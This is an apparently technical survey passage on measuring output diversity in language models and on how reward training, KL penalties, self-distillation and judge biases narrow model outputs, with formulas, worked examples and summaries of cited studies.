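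Longer texts get lower scores because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this. The number of different n-grams, N, is divided by the number that C random draws from V equally likely n-grams would produce on average, where C is the total number of n-grams in the text:

$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-(1-1/V)^{C}\right]}$$

Drawing words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 gives about 95 different words after 100 draws and about 865 after 2,000. A 2,000-word text with 865 different words therefore has a corrected score of 1, although its uncorrected score is 0.43.

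Neither score can detect an idea repeated in different words. For example, "Time is a river" and "The years flow past like a stream" express the same idea but share no two-word sequence.

### Meaning

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Wang, Wong and Belkin used for their similarity reward, are the usual way to compare meanings. For K answers with embeddings e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>K</sub>, the average distance over all pairs is

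$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\right)$$

Variety in wording and variety in meaning can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with its base model, which has had no post-training. On story prompts, the reasoning version's outputs were more varied in wording (an EAD score of 0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model) but less varied in meaning (an average embedding distance of 0.20, compared with 0.54).

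Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so their embeddings are similar even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some of the repetition is therefore real, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

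Diversity can also be measured with an inference model, a classifier that labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Grouping answers that imply one another and counting the groups gives the number of logically distinct claims. Karouzos and colleagues instead average the classifier's outputs over pairs of answers, on a scale where a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. On prompts about contested topics, the reasoning model still scored above 1 after losing 78% of its embedding diversity. The researchers could not tell whether its answers expressed a range of opinions or were incoherent. The method suits opinions better than metaphors, since "time is a river" neither implies nor contradicts "time is a thief".

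### The effective number of answers

Researchers can also sort the answers by idea and count them. Suppose a model writes eight metaphors about time, of which five use a river, two a weaver and one a glacier. The shares p are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. The effective number of answers is the exponential of their entropy:

$$e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}=e^{0.90}\approx 2.5$$

The model's output is about as varied as if it had two and a half equally common ideas, even though three ideas appear.

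A second measure is the chance that two answers share an idea. Eight answers form 28 pairs. The five river answers form ten matching pairs and the two weaver answers form one, so the chance is 11/28, or 39%. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) call this the collision probability. If the model's true probabilities are known, the collision probability is the sum of their squares, and its inverse is another effective number.

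Here the inverse is 28/11, again about 2.5, but the two effective numbers can differ a lot. If a model uses the river 80% of the time and twenty other ideas 1% of the time each, the entropy version gives 3.0 and the collision version gives 1.6, because rare ideas count for much less in the collision version. Two equally common ideas can also give the same value as one dominant idea with many rare ones, so Schaeffer and colleagues report the share of the most common idea alongside the effective number.

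The way answers are counted can affect measured diversity more than the choice of formula. In Schaeffer and colleagues' 750 metaphors about time, 132 answers offered several comparisons. The effective number was 6.2 when they counted every comparison, but 1.9 for the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor. The language model that labelled the answers also treated river, tide and ocean as separate ideas, and merging them would lower both numbers.

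The Vendi score avoids sorting by using a similarity for every pair of answers. The procedure is to put the similarities in a K × K table, divide every entry by K, find the table's eigenvalues λ, and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi}=e^{-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i}$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and can be treated as the shares of separate ideas. If two metaphors have a similarity of 1 when they share an idea and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues in the example are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and the score is again 2.5. But if different ideas have a similarity of 0.7, as Schaeffer and colleagues typically found, the score falls to 1.7 even though the ideas are the same.

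Even measures that use the same embeddings can disagree. Of Schaeffer and colleagues' topics, time was one of the least varied by average similarity but one of the most varied by two measures of how many directions the embeddings spread in. The answers about time clustered tightly around the idea of a river, but the small differences between them went in many directions.

### Why noise scores well

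All of these measures can give high scores to bad text, such as a string of random words that never repeat. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes effective semantic diversity, which measures variety only among outputs of acceptable quality.

One measure of diversity was first applied to 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input but leave the program's purpose to the model. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return identical outputs on all the tests, however different the code looks. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled. If 12 of 32 programs are valid and those 12 behave in eight different ways, the score is 8/32, or 0.25.

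Models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than SFT models on this measure, though their code was less varied in wording and structure. DPO models also scored higher than SFT models, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The valid programs from preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from SFT models, but preference-trained models still produced more distinct valid programs because more of their programs were valid.

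Stories have no equivalent of a program that runs. For 100 story prompts, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each story's quality V from 0 to 1 and the similarity of each pair, and scored the pair as

$$V(y)\times V(y')\times\left(1-\text{Sim}(y,y')\right)$$

These are the results, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that received only the story prompt.

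| Training | Quality | Raw diversity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| SFT, then DPO and PPO | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

The base model falls from first place to last, and the preference-trained models, which had at most half the SFT model's raw diversity, score nearly the same as it. Shypula and colleagues also report a large, statistically significant advantage for preference training on stories, but their raw scores do not support this. Averaged over four base models and three prompt formats, SFT and DPO both score 16.9. The models with a further reinforcement learning stage average 18.7, while the matching SFT models average 19.4.

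The near tie also depends on the formula multiplying by quality twice. For the table's SFT and PPO models, the products are 0.59² × 0.60 and 0.91² × 0.25, both about 0.21. Multiplying by quality once would put SFT clearly ahead, 0.35 to 0.23. Users differ in how much variety they would give up for better quality. Someone who generates thirty stories and throws away the bad ones may prefer the SFT model, while someone who reads a single story has little use for variety.

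When answers can be checked, researchers can measure how much of the lost diversity came from eliminating mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average embedding distance among all outputs and among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the diversity loss also appeared among correct outputs, so most of it was not due to eliminating mistakes. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%.

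### Similar content in different forms

A single score for the similarity of two answers reflects both their content and their form. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the two with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style.

In one study of what makes two answers seem similar to people, eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. Overall ratings depended mostly on meaning, but form still mattered after controlling for meaning. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 with those of form, which was not statistically significant. In one pair, two explanations of a linear graph had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators rated their overall similarity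 2 out of 5. The explanations contained incompatible definitions, and one was far longer, with headings and lists.

A sentence-by-sentence comparison using the same embedding model correlated better with the ratings of meaning, at 0.61. For each sentence in one answer, it finds the most similar sentence in the other and averages these similarities, then repeats the process in reverse.

Qiu and colleagues then collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 prompts. For every measure they calculated the average distance between answers from one model, between answers from two models, and between random pairs taken from all prompts and models. Their normalised similarity is

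$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{two models}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{one model}}}$$

The measure equals 1 when two models' answers differ no more than one model's own answers do, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs.

| Measure | One model | Two models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
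| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of a stock closing line | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models' answers share broad content, grammar and emotional tone, but differ in vocabulary, length, headings and the stock phrases that open and close them. An embedding of the whole answer does not capture most of these differences.

The values of N exaggerate the contrast because random pairs usually answer different prompts. Their topics differ, so their embeddings are very distant, which pushes N towards 1. A closing line such as "I hope this helps" depends little on the topic, so the closing lines of random pairs differ about as much as those of two models answering the same prompt, and N has to be near 0. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the random baseline works less well for such properties, and they treat N as a relative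 ranking. The raw embedding distance between two models was still 74% larger than the distance within one model.

Their comparison over time uses raw distances, which avoids this problem. Across five open model families, the embedding distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, which suggests that models are converging, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and increased on 14 of them. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures with a significant change. Model sizes and designs also changed between releases, so these trends can't be attributed to training methods alone.

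### What to compare a score with

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the right amount of diversity depends on the task. An effective number of 2.5 therefore can't be judged good or bad on its own. The highest score, where every answer is different, makes sense for a user who wants eight ideas for a story, but if eight answers to a medical question were incompatible, at least seven would be wrong.

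Comparing a model with its base model under the same sampling settings shows what post-training changed. But some of the base model's variety comes from mistakes, as the table of stories shows, and the base model may already favour the river because writers on the web do.

When a model is meant to represent what people would say, its answers should vary about as much as theirs. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of human answers to the same prompt. If 20% of pairs of metaphors about time from different people shared an idea, the model in the example, at 39%, would have a ratio of about 2, meaning it has about half as many effective choices as people do. A ratio below 1 would mean its answers vary more than people's. The human answers should come from many people, because one writer who produces fifty metaphors may repeat ideas more than fifty writers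 who produce one each.

The ratio can also be exactly 1 when the model and the community favor different answers, for example when the model chooses the river five times out of eight and the community chooses the thief just as often. One therefore has to check which answers are common in each.

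## Why would training on a reward narrow the outputs?

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied even if the judge never makes a mistake. The objective moves probability towards answers that score slightly higher, and some algorithms also favour whichever good answer was already common. A judge biased towards familiar text narrows the answers further by giving common ones higher scores.

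### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The derivative of J must therefore have the same value, λ, for every answer:

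$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)=\lambda$$

Solving for π(y) gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers. The result is standard, and Sharma and colleagues used it in their bandit problem. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) derive it in full in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*.

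Suppose the reference model writes only four metaphors about time, and the judge scores them between 0.6 and 0.8. The last two columns give the best policy for two strengths of the penalty.

| Metaphor | Reference | Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Thief | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Weaver | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Glacier | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
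| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

The river's reward is 0.1 higher than the thief's, which multiplies the river's odds against the thief by 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by 148 when β is 0.02. The thief and the weaver have equal rewards, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2 for any β. If all four rewards were equal, the policy would keep the reference proportions. The narrowing comes from small differences in reward, which a weak penalty magnifies. On a task without ground truth, those differences may reflect only a quirk of the judge.

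GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When the reference model writes the answers, that standard deviation is about 0.064, so a gap of 0.1 becomes about 1.6 before the penalty applies. These figures show which way training pushes the model more than where it is likely to end up, because real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out.

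*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could write, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. With β at 0.02, the glacier has a probability of about 1 in 90,000, so users would almost never see it.

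### Forward and reverse KL

Unlike RL, SFT at its optimum produces each answer in the same proportion as the training examples do. It uses no score, so it doesn't magnify small differences in quality, but it also reproduces the bad answers in its data.

Researchers often describe the contrast in terms of the direction of the KL divergence. For a target distribution p and a policy q, the two directions are

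$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Forward KL is large when the policy rarely gives an answer that is common in the target, while reverse KL is large when the policy often gives an answer that is rare in the target. Suppose the target is 49.5% river, 49.5% glacier and 1% gibberish, and a limited policy can be either concentrated, with 98% river and 1% for each alternative, or even, with a third for each. Forward KL is 1.59 for the concentrated policy and 0.36 for the even one, so minimising it selects the even policy, although a third of that policy's output is gibberish. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the concentrated policy and 0.91 for the even one, so minimising it selects the concentrated policy, which rarely writes about the glacier.

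SFT minimises forward KL from its data. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimises reverse KL, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows with an identity that holds for any policy q:

$$J(q)=\beta\left[\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

Since Z doesn't depend on q, the policy with the highest J is the one closest to π* in reverse KL. A common explanation of mode collapse is therefore that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", so the policy converges on one good answer and drops the others.

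*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) rejects this as a general explanation. The direction of the divergence matters only when choosing between policies that don't match the target, π*. A policy flexible enough to match π* exactly can reach zero divergence in both directions, and π* itself gives the river 99% in the table. The paper therefore describes collapse as the natural result of optimising the objective correctly.

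They also argue that reversing the penalty doesn't help, and the four metaphors bear this out. With a forward penalty, β KL(π<sub>ref</sub>‖π), the same method of derivation gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The river now gets 0.65 when β is 0.1 and 0.90 when β is 0.02, and the effective number falls from 3.6 to 2.7 and then 1.5. The forward penalty is somewhat gentler, particularly to the rarest answers, but a weak one still leaves a single dominant metaphor.

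GX-Chen and colleagues identify equal rewards as another common setting in which the target is concentrated. Equal rewards keep the reference model's proportions, so the concentration must come from that model. If the reference model produces the river metaphor 95% of the time, the best policy does too, however good the other metaphors are. They rescale the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to every group of high-scoring answers, and report that this improves diversity in language models and in models that design molecules, with either direction of KL.

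### Collapse without a penalty

Some developers drop the KL penalty when they train models to reason, on the grounds that it holds the policy back. Nothing in the objective then ties equally good answers to their reference proportions. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens to the proportions in a simplified model. Each possible answer has an adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, which gives

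$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The probability is a multiplier because an answer that is sampled twice as often also gets twice as many updates.

Training on a reward can favor one output over another even when both earn the same reward. Suppose a policy writes a river metaphor 40% of the time, an equally good glacier metaphor 20% and nonsense 40%. Each metaphor earns a reward of 1 and the nonsense earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both metaphors have an advantage of 0.4. Each output's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the river and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the glacier. By the time the nonsense has fallen to 1%, the river is at 88% and the glacier at 11%, so the ratio between them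 has grown from 2:1 to 8:1. The best policy under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at 2:1.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the leading answer's lead grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. The first claim is too strong for this example, because both advantages shrink towards zero as the nonsense disappears. The river's lead therefore grows ever more slowly, though in theory it never stops growing. If every answer had the same reward from the start, all the advantages would be zero and the exact gradient would change nothing.

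Sinha and colleagues also say that their result holds with a KL penalty or a bonus for randomness, but their proof has no such term in the objective, and adding one changes the best policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 possible actions, where two separate blocks of 25 actions earned the same reward. GRPO kept both blocks at every positive penalty they tried. A weak penalty may still fail to prevent the narrowing that Sinha and colleagues describe, but their theorem doesn't show that it must.

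One of their experiments shows that training can also favor an outcome because there are more ways to reach it. A policy moves through a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards, with 35 routes to the first and 7 to the second. Under GRPO, the policy reached both endpoints early in training but ended up at the first almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. Similarly, in language, an idea with many phrasings starts with more total probability than an idea with few, and every phrasing that succeeds adds to its lead.

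### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues remove the multiplier by dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. In the simplified model, the policy then settles at

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

so that answers are common in proportion to their rewards. For the four metaphors in the earlier table, the shares would be 0.29, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.21.

In practice, the probability of each kind of answer is estimated from its share of the group that GRPO compares. Suppose a policy writes eight metaphors, five about rivers, two about weavers and one about a glacier, and all eight earn a reward of 1. Ordinary GRPO would give every answer an advantage of zero. Dividing each reward by the observed share of its kind (5/8, 2/8 or 1/8) turns the rewards into 1.6, 4 and 8, with an average of 3 across the eight answers. Training then makes the river metaphors less likely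 and the glacier metaphor much more likely. A floor on the estimated share keeps one rare answer from dominating the update. With a floor of 0.2, the glacier metaphor's reward is 5 instead of 8.

A test of reward scaling used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which researchers can list every correct answer, such as all the block structures that look the same from above. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with ordinary GRPO found 16.0% of the correct answers to puzzles about cause and effect, 31.6% for block structures and 9.5% for logical formulas. Scaling the rewards raised these figures to 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%. Both versions had a KL penalty. The comparison has no figures for the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether ordinary GRPO reduced coverage or failed to increase it. The results also depend on the settings. With eight answers per group, the model found 27.5% of the correct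 answers to the cause-and-effect puzzles with a floor of 0.1 and 42.0% with a floor of 0.2.

The method is harder to apply to stories because the software must detect when two answers are the same, and two versions of one plot can have hardly a sentence in common. The method also works best when bad answers get no reward, as in these puzzles. An AI judge that scores from 1 to 10 gives every answer some reward, so a story scored 4 would be half as likely as one scored 8. There are far more ways to write a mediocre story than a good one, so mediocre stories could together have most of the probability.

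### Pass-or-fail scores

Many rewards have only two values, such as those from a unit test or a judge that replies "yes" or "no". Without a penalty, such a reward doesn't favor varied outputs over repetitive ones, because a policy that always writes the same passing answer has the same average reward of 1 as a policy that spreads its probability over every passing answer.

Dymetman shows that, in principle, a KL penalty resolves the tie in favour of variety. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with the failing answers removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. If the judge passes the river, the thief and the weaver but fails the glacier, their shares become 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The same β can produce very different pass rates in two models, depending on the reference model. A 90% pass rate requires a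 β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about twice that if it passes half the time.

A real policy may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. His policy chooses the third digit based only on the second, so it can't check the rule directly. Its surest way to pass is to keep repeating one digit.

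| Distribution | Effective number of sequences | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | about 22 | fairly even over all 27 |
| Filtered model | about 7 | all nine that pass |
| Trained policy, β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 97% on 000, 111 and 222 |
| Trained policy, β = 0.1 | 1.2 | 97% on 000 |
| Trained policy, β = 0.01 | 1.0 | 99.6% on 000 |

Dymetman attributes the collapse to the policy's inability to match the filtered model. That explains the fall to three sequences but probably not the fall to one. A policy that picked the first digit at random and then repeated it would also pass every time, and its KL penalty would be smaller than that of a policy that always writes 000. It would therefore score higher on the objective, but training seems not to have found it. Dymetman found a similar failure with an unrestricted policy, which could represent the filtered model exactly but still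 collapsed when β was small. Starting from a policy that he had already trained with a larger β substantially reduced the problem. Sinha and colleagues describe an early advantage for common answers, which would account for this.

Dymetman recommends objectives based on the forward divergence from the filtered model, which measures how well the policy covers a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues found that forward KL fails too, but they used it as a penalty that pulls the policy towards the reference model. In Dymetman's own example, though, the restricted policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model's 35%. A policy that can't separate good answers from bad ones has to give up either variety or quality.

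### Learning from one's own best answers

On-policy self-distillation replaces the reward with guidance from the model itself. The model, acting as the student, writes several answers, and a program identifies the correct ones. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives the same question and one of the correct answers as a demonstration. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's on the answers the student wrote. The student gets a correction for every token, while GRPO gives one score for the whole answer.

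Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the best policy for this objective with a KL penalty towards the starting model:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{d}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]\right)$$

Here d is a demonstration, and the logarithm measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the model is given d. In ordinary reinforcement learning, two correct answers receive the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. In self-distillation, the answer that resembles more of the demonstrations becomes more probable relative to the other.

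Suppose the model gives one correct answer a probability of 20% and another 10%, so the first serves as the demonstration twice as often. Suppose also that seeing an answer doubles its probability and halves the other's. The average change in log probability is then +0.23 for the first answer and −0.23 for the second. Without a penalty, the ratio between their probabilities rises from 2 to 3.2. A stronger penalty reduces this change but doesn't reverse it. In practice the teacher is a moving average of the student, so each round of training starts from a more uneven distribution than the last. In the simulation with two rewarded blocks, self-distillation ended with one block at every penalty strength.

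In tests on science questions, a model answered at least as many questions correctly on the first attempt as one trained with GRPO, but extra attempts helped it less.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, one attempt | Qwen3-8B, any of 16 | Olmo-3-7B, one attempt | Olmo-3-7B, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The 16-attempt figures are a doubtful measure of useful variety because the questions were multiple-choice, and a model that guesses at random among four options will almost certainly pick the right one within 16 attempts. A second task gives better evidence. A small Qwen model had to find a route through a network whose branches consisted of different kinds of things, such as birds or fruits, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues counted how many kinds appeared in 64 attempts. Self-distillation produced the fewest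 kinds. Using varied demonstrations from other models didn't fix this, whereas SFT on varied examples would reproduce their variety if it reached its optimum.

All of these tasks had answer keys. Song and colleagues also used a method they describe as self-distillation in their story-writing experiments, but it trained the model on revised answers in proportion to their scores, so the formula above doesn't apply to it directly.

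### A judge's taste for the familiar

So far the rewards have been fixed numbers unrelated to how common an answer is. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that reward depends strongly on how common an answer is, and that this dependence, not the algorithm, is the fundamental cause of mode collapse. They hypothesise that the people who label preference data systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias, in line with well-established findings in cognitive psychology.

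The simplest way to write the bias is as a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The strength of the bias is α. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If the four metaphors are equally good, the last factor cancels. When α equals β, the policy squares each reference probability and rescales, so 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. When β is a fifth of α, the exponent is six instead of two, and the river's probability rises to 0.84. Without the bias, equally good metaphors would keep their reference proportions. With the unequal rewards from the first table and α = β = 0.1, the river's probability is 0.76 and the effective number is 2.0, compared with 2.5 without the bias.

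In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) study the extreme case in which the log-probability is the entire reward. The best policy then raises the reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β. In their analysis, whether the answers improve depends on the covariance between quality and probability. On reasoning problems, the model's most probable answers are often correct. For metaphors the relationship could be weak, and training would then reduce variety without improving quality much.

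They also show that this differs from sampling at a lower temperature, because the power applies to the whole answer. Suppose half of a model's answers open with the river and always continue with the same stock sentence, while the other half open with the glacier and continue in ten equally likely ways. Squaring the probability of each complete answer gives the river opening a total of 0.25 and the glacier opening 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. After rescaling, the river opening has a probability of 91%. Lowering the temperature of each token separately would have left the two openings at 50% each. A bonus for familiar text therefore especially lowers the probability of ideas that people express in many ways.

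Zhang and colleagues found a bias toward familiar text in preference data sets, and *Verbalized Sampling* gives it "a central role in mode collapse". Finding the bias in the labels supports the first half of the argument, that training on them rewards familiarity. It doesn't establish how much of the observed collapse the labels cause, since small differences in true quality and a weak penalty would produce the same pattern. Familiar text may also be clearer, so an estimate of α is reliable only if it controls well for quality. The labels also came from people, so whether AI judges have the same bias remains open.

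### Does post-training give judges that taste?

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* addresses part of that last question. An AI judge is usually a post-trained model, so if post-training increased its preference for predictable text, it would reward policies for the same narrowing it had undergone. The study tested the base, SFT and DPO versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

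After training, the models wrote more predictable stories. Predictability is measured by a story's average negative log-probability per token under the base model of the other family, where a lower value means a more predictable story. This value fell by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24 to 25% for Zephyr.

Post-training hardly changed the models' preferences as judges. For each version of a model, the study estimated how much more often it picked a story as the story's predictability rose, with length held constant. OLMo-2's base model already slightly favoured the more predictable story, by about 2.6 percentage points on an average pair. Zephyr's judges showed no such preference, and after DPO their estimates leaned towards the less predictable story. Post-training did not increase the preference for predictable stories by as much as one percentage point in either family.

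This is evidence against the explanation that post-training instils typicality bias in AI judges. The judges could still have the bias, because the study measured the change from the base model, where OLMo-2's lean was already present. Other work cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that judges give predictable text higher scores than human raters do. The study also doesn't directly test the hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues, which concerns human labels.

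A judge's preference that looks negligible could also matter in training. If two equally good stories differ only in predictability and the judge picks the more predictable one 52.6% of the time, a reward model that learned this preference exactly would score that story 0.10 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of producing it over the other story by 2.8. The study had only ten prompts, and its upper bound allows the preference to have grown by another 2.7 points on an average pair. At 55.3%, the multiplier would be about 8. The experiment can therefore rule out a large shift in the judge's preference, but a smaller shift that it can't rule out could still narrow a policy.

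The pairs also don't isolate the effect of predictability, because each pair compared stories from two different training stages, and training changes more than predictability. A follow-up tried to vary predictability alone and failed, because making Zephyr's stories less predictable also made some of them incoherent.

The judges' sensitivity to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared grew more clearly with training. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked which story was "better", every judge reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. When asked which was "more creative", both base models still reliably preferred the story, but none of the trained judges did, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A developer who tried to counter typicality bias by asking one of these small judges to reward creativity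 could end up rewarding incoherent text.

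## At which stage of training do outputs become less varied?

Only some stages of post-training use AI feedback as the training signal. To find out at which stage a model's outputs become less varied, researchers sample answers from its checkpoints, the copies that developers save after each stage.

### Reinforcement learning after human examples

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. (This is not the Kirk who led PRISM-X.) They trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, starting with SFT on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used PPO to train the SFT model on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05.

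GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. The reinforcement learning policy's summaries won more often than the SFT model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were new to both models. Both models did worse on the news articles by about the same amount, so the policy did not generalise better than the SFT model. In a second experiment, on chatbot instructions, the policy did generalise better. Its performance fell much less than the SFT model's when the requests had several steps and differed a lot from the training data.

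Kirk and colleagues then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The policy's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though they contradicted one another about as often, as measured by an inference model. The loss of variety across different posts was much smaller. Five sizes of OPT, another model family, showed the same pattern.

The reward model's preferences can't fully explain the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues also had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so PPO itself must have caused some of the narrowing. A stronger KL penalty made the summaries of each post even more alike, although it should have preserved more variety according to the formula for the best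 policy. PPO may have ended far from that policy.

This experiment starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In the instruction experiment, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and reinforcement learning. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. Another possible explanation is that SFT had already narrowed the outputs, which left less variety for reinforcement learning to remove. A single OpenAI model had written all the example answers to the instructions, while many different people had written the Reddit summaries.

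A single diversity score per stage can also miss some changes in diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Three versions of one model

Olmo 3 is better for separating the stages because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published checkpoints and training data for three versions built on the same base model. The Think version reasons in writing before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The RL-Zero version is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, including six variants of RL-Zero.

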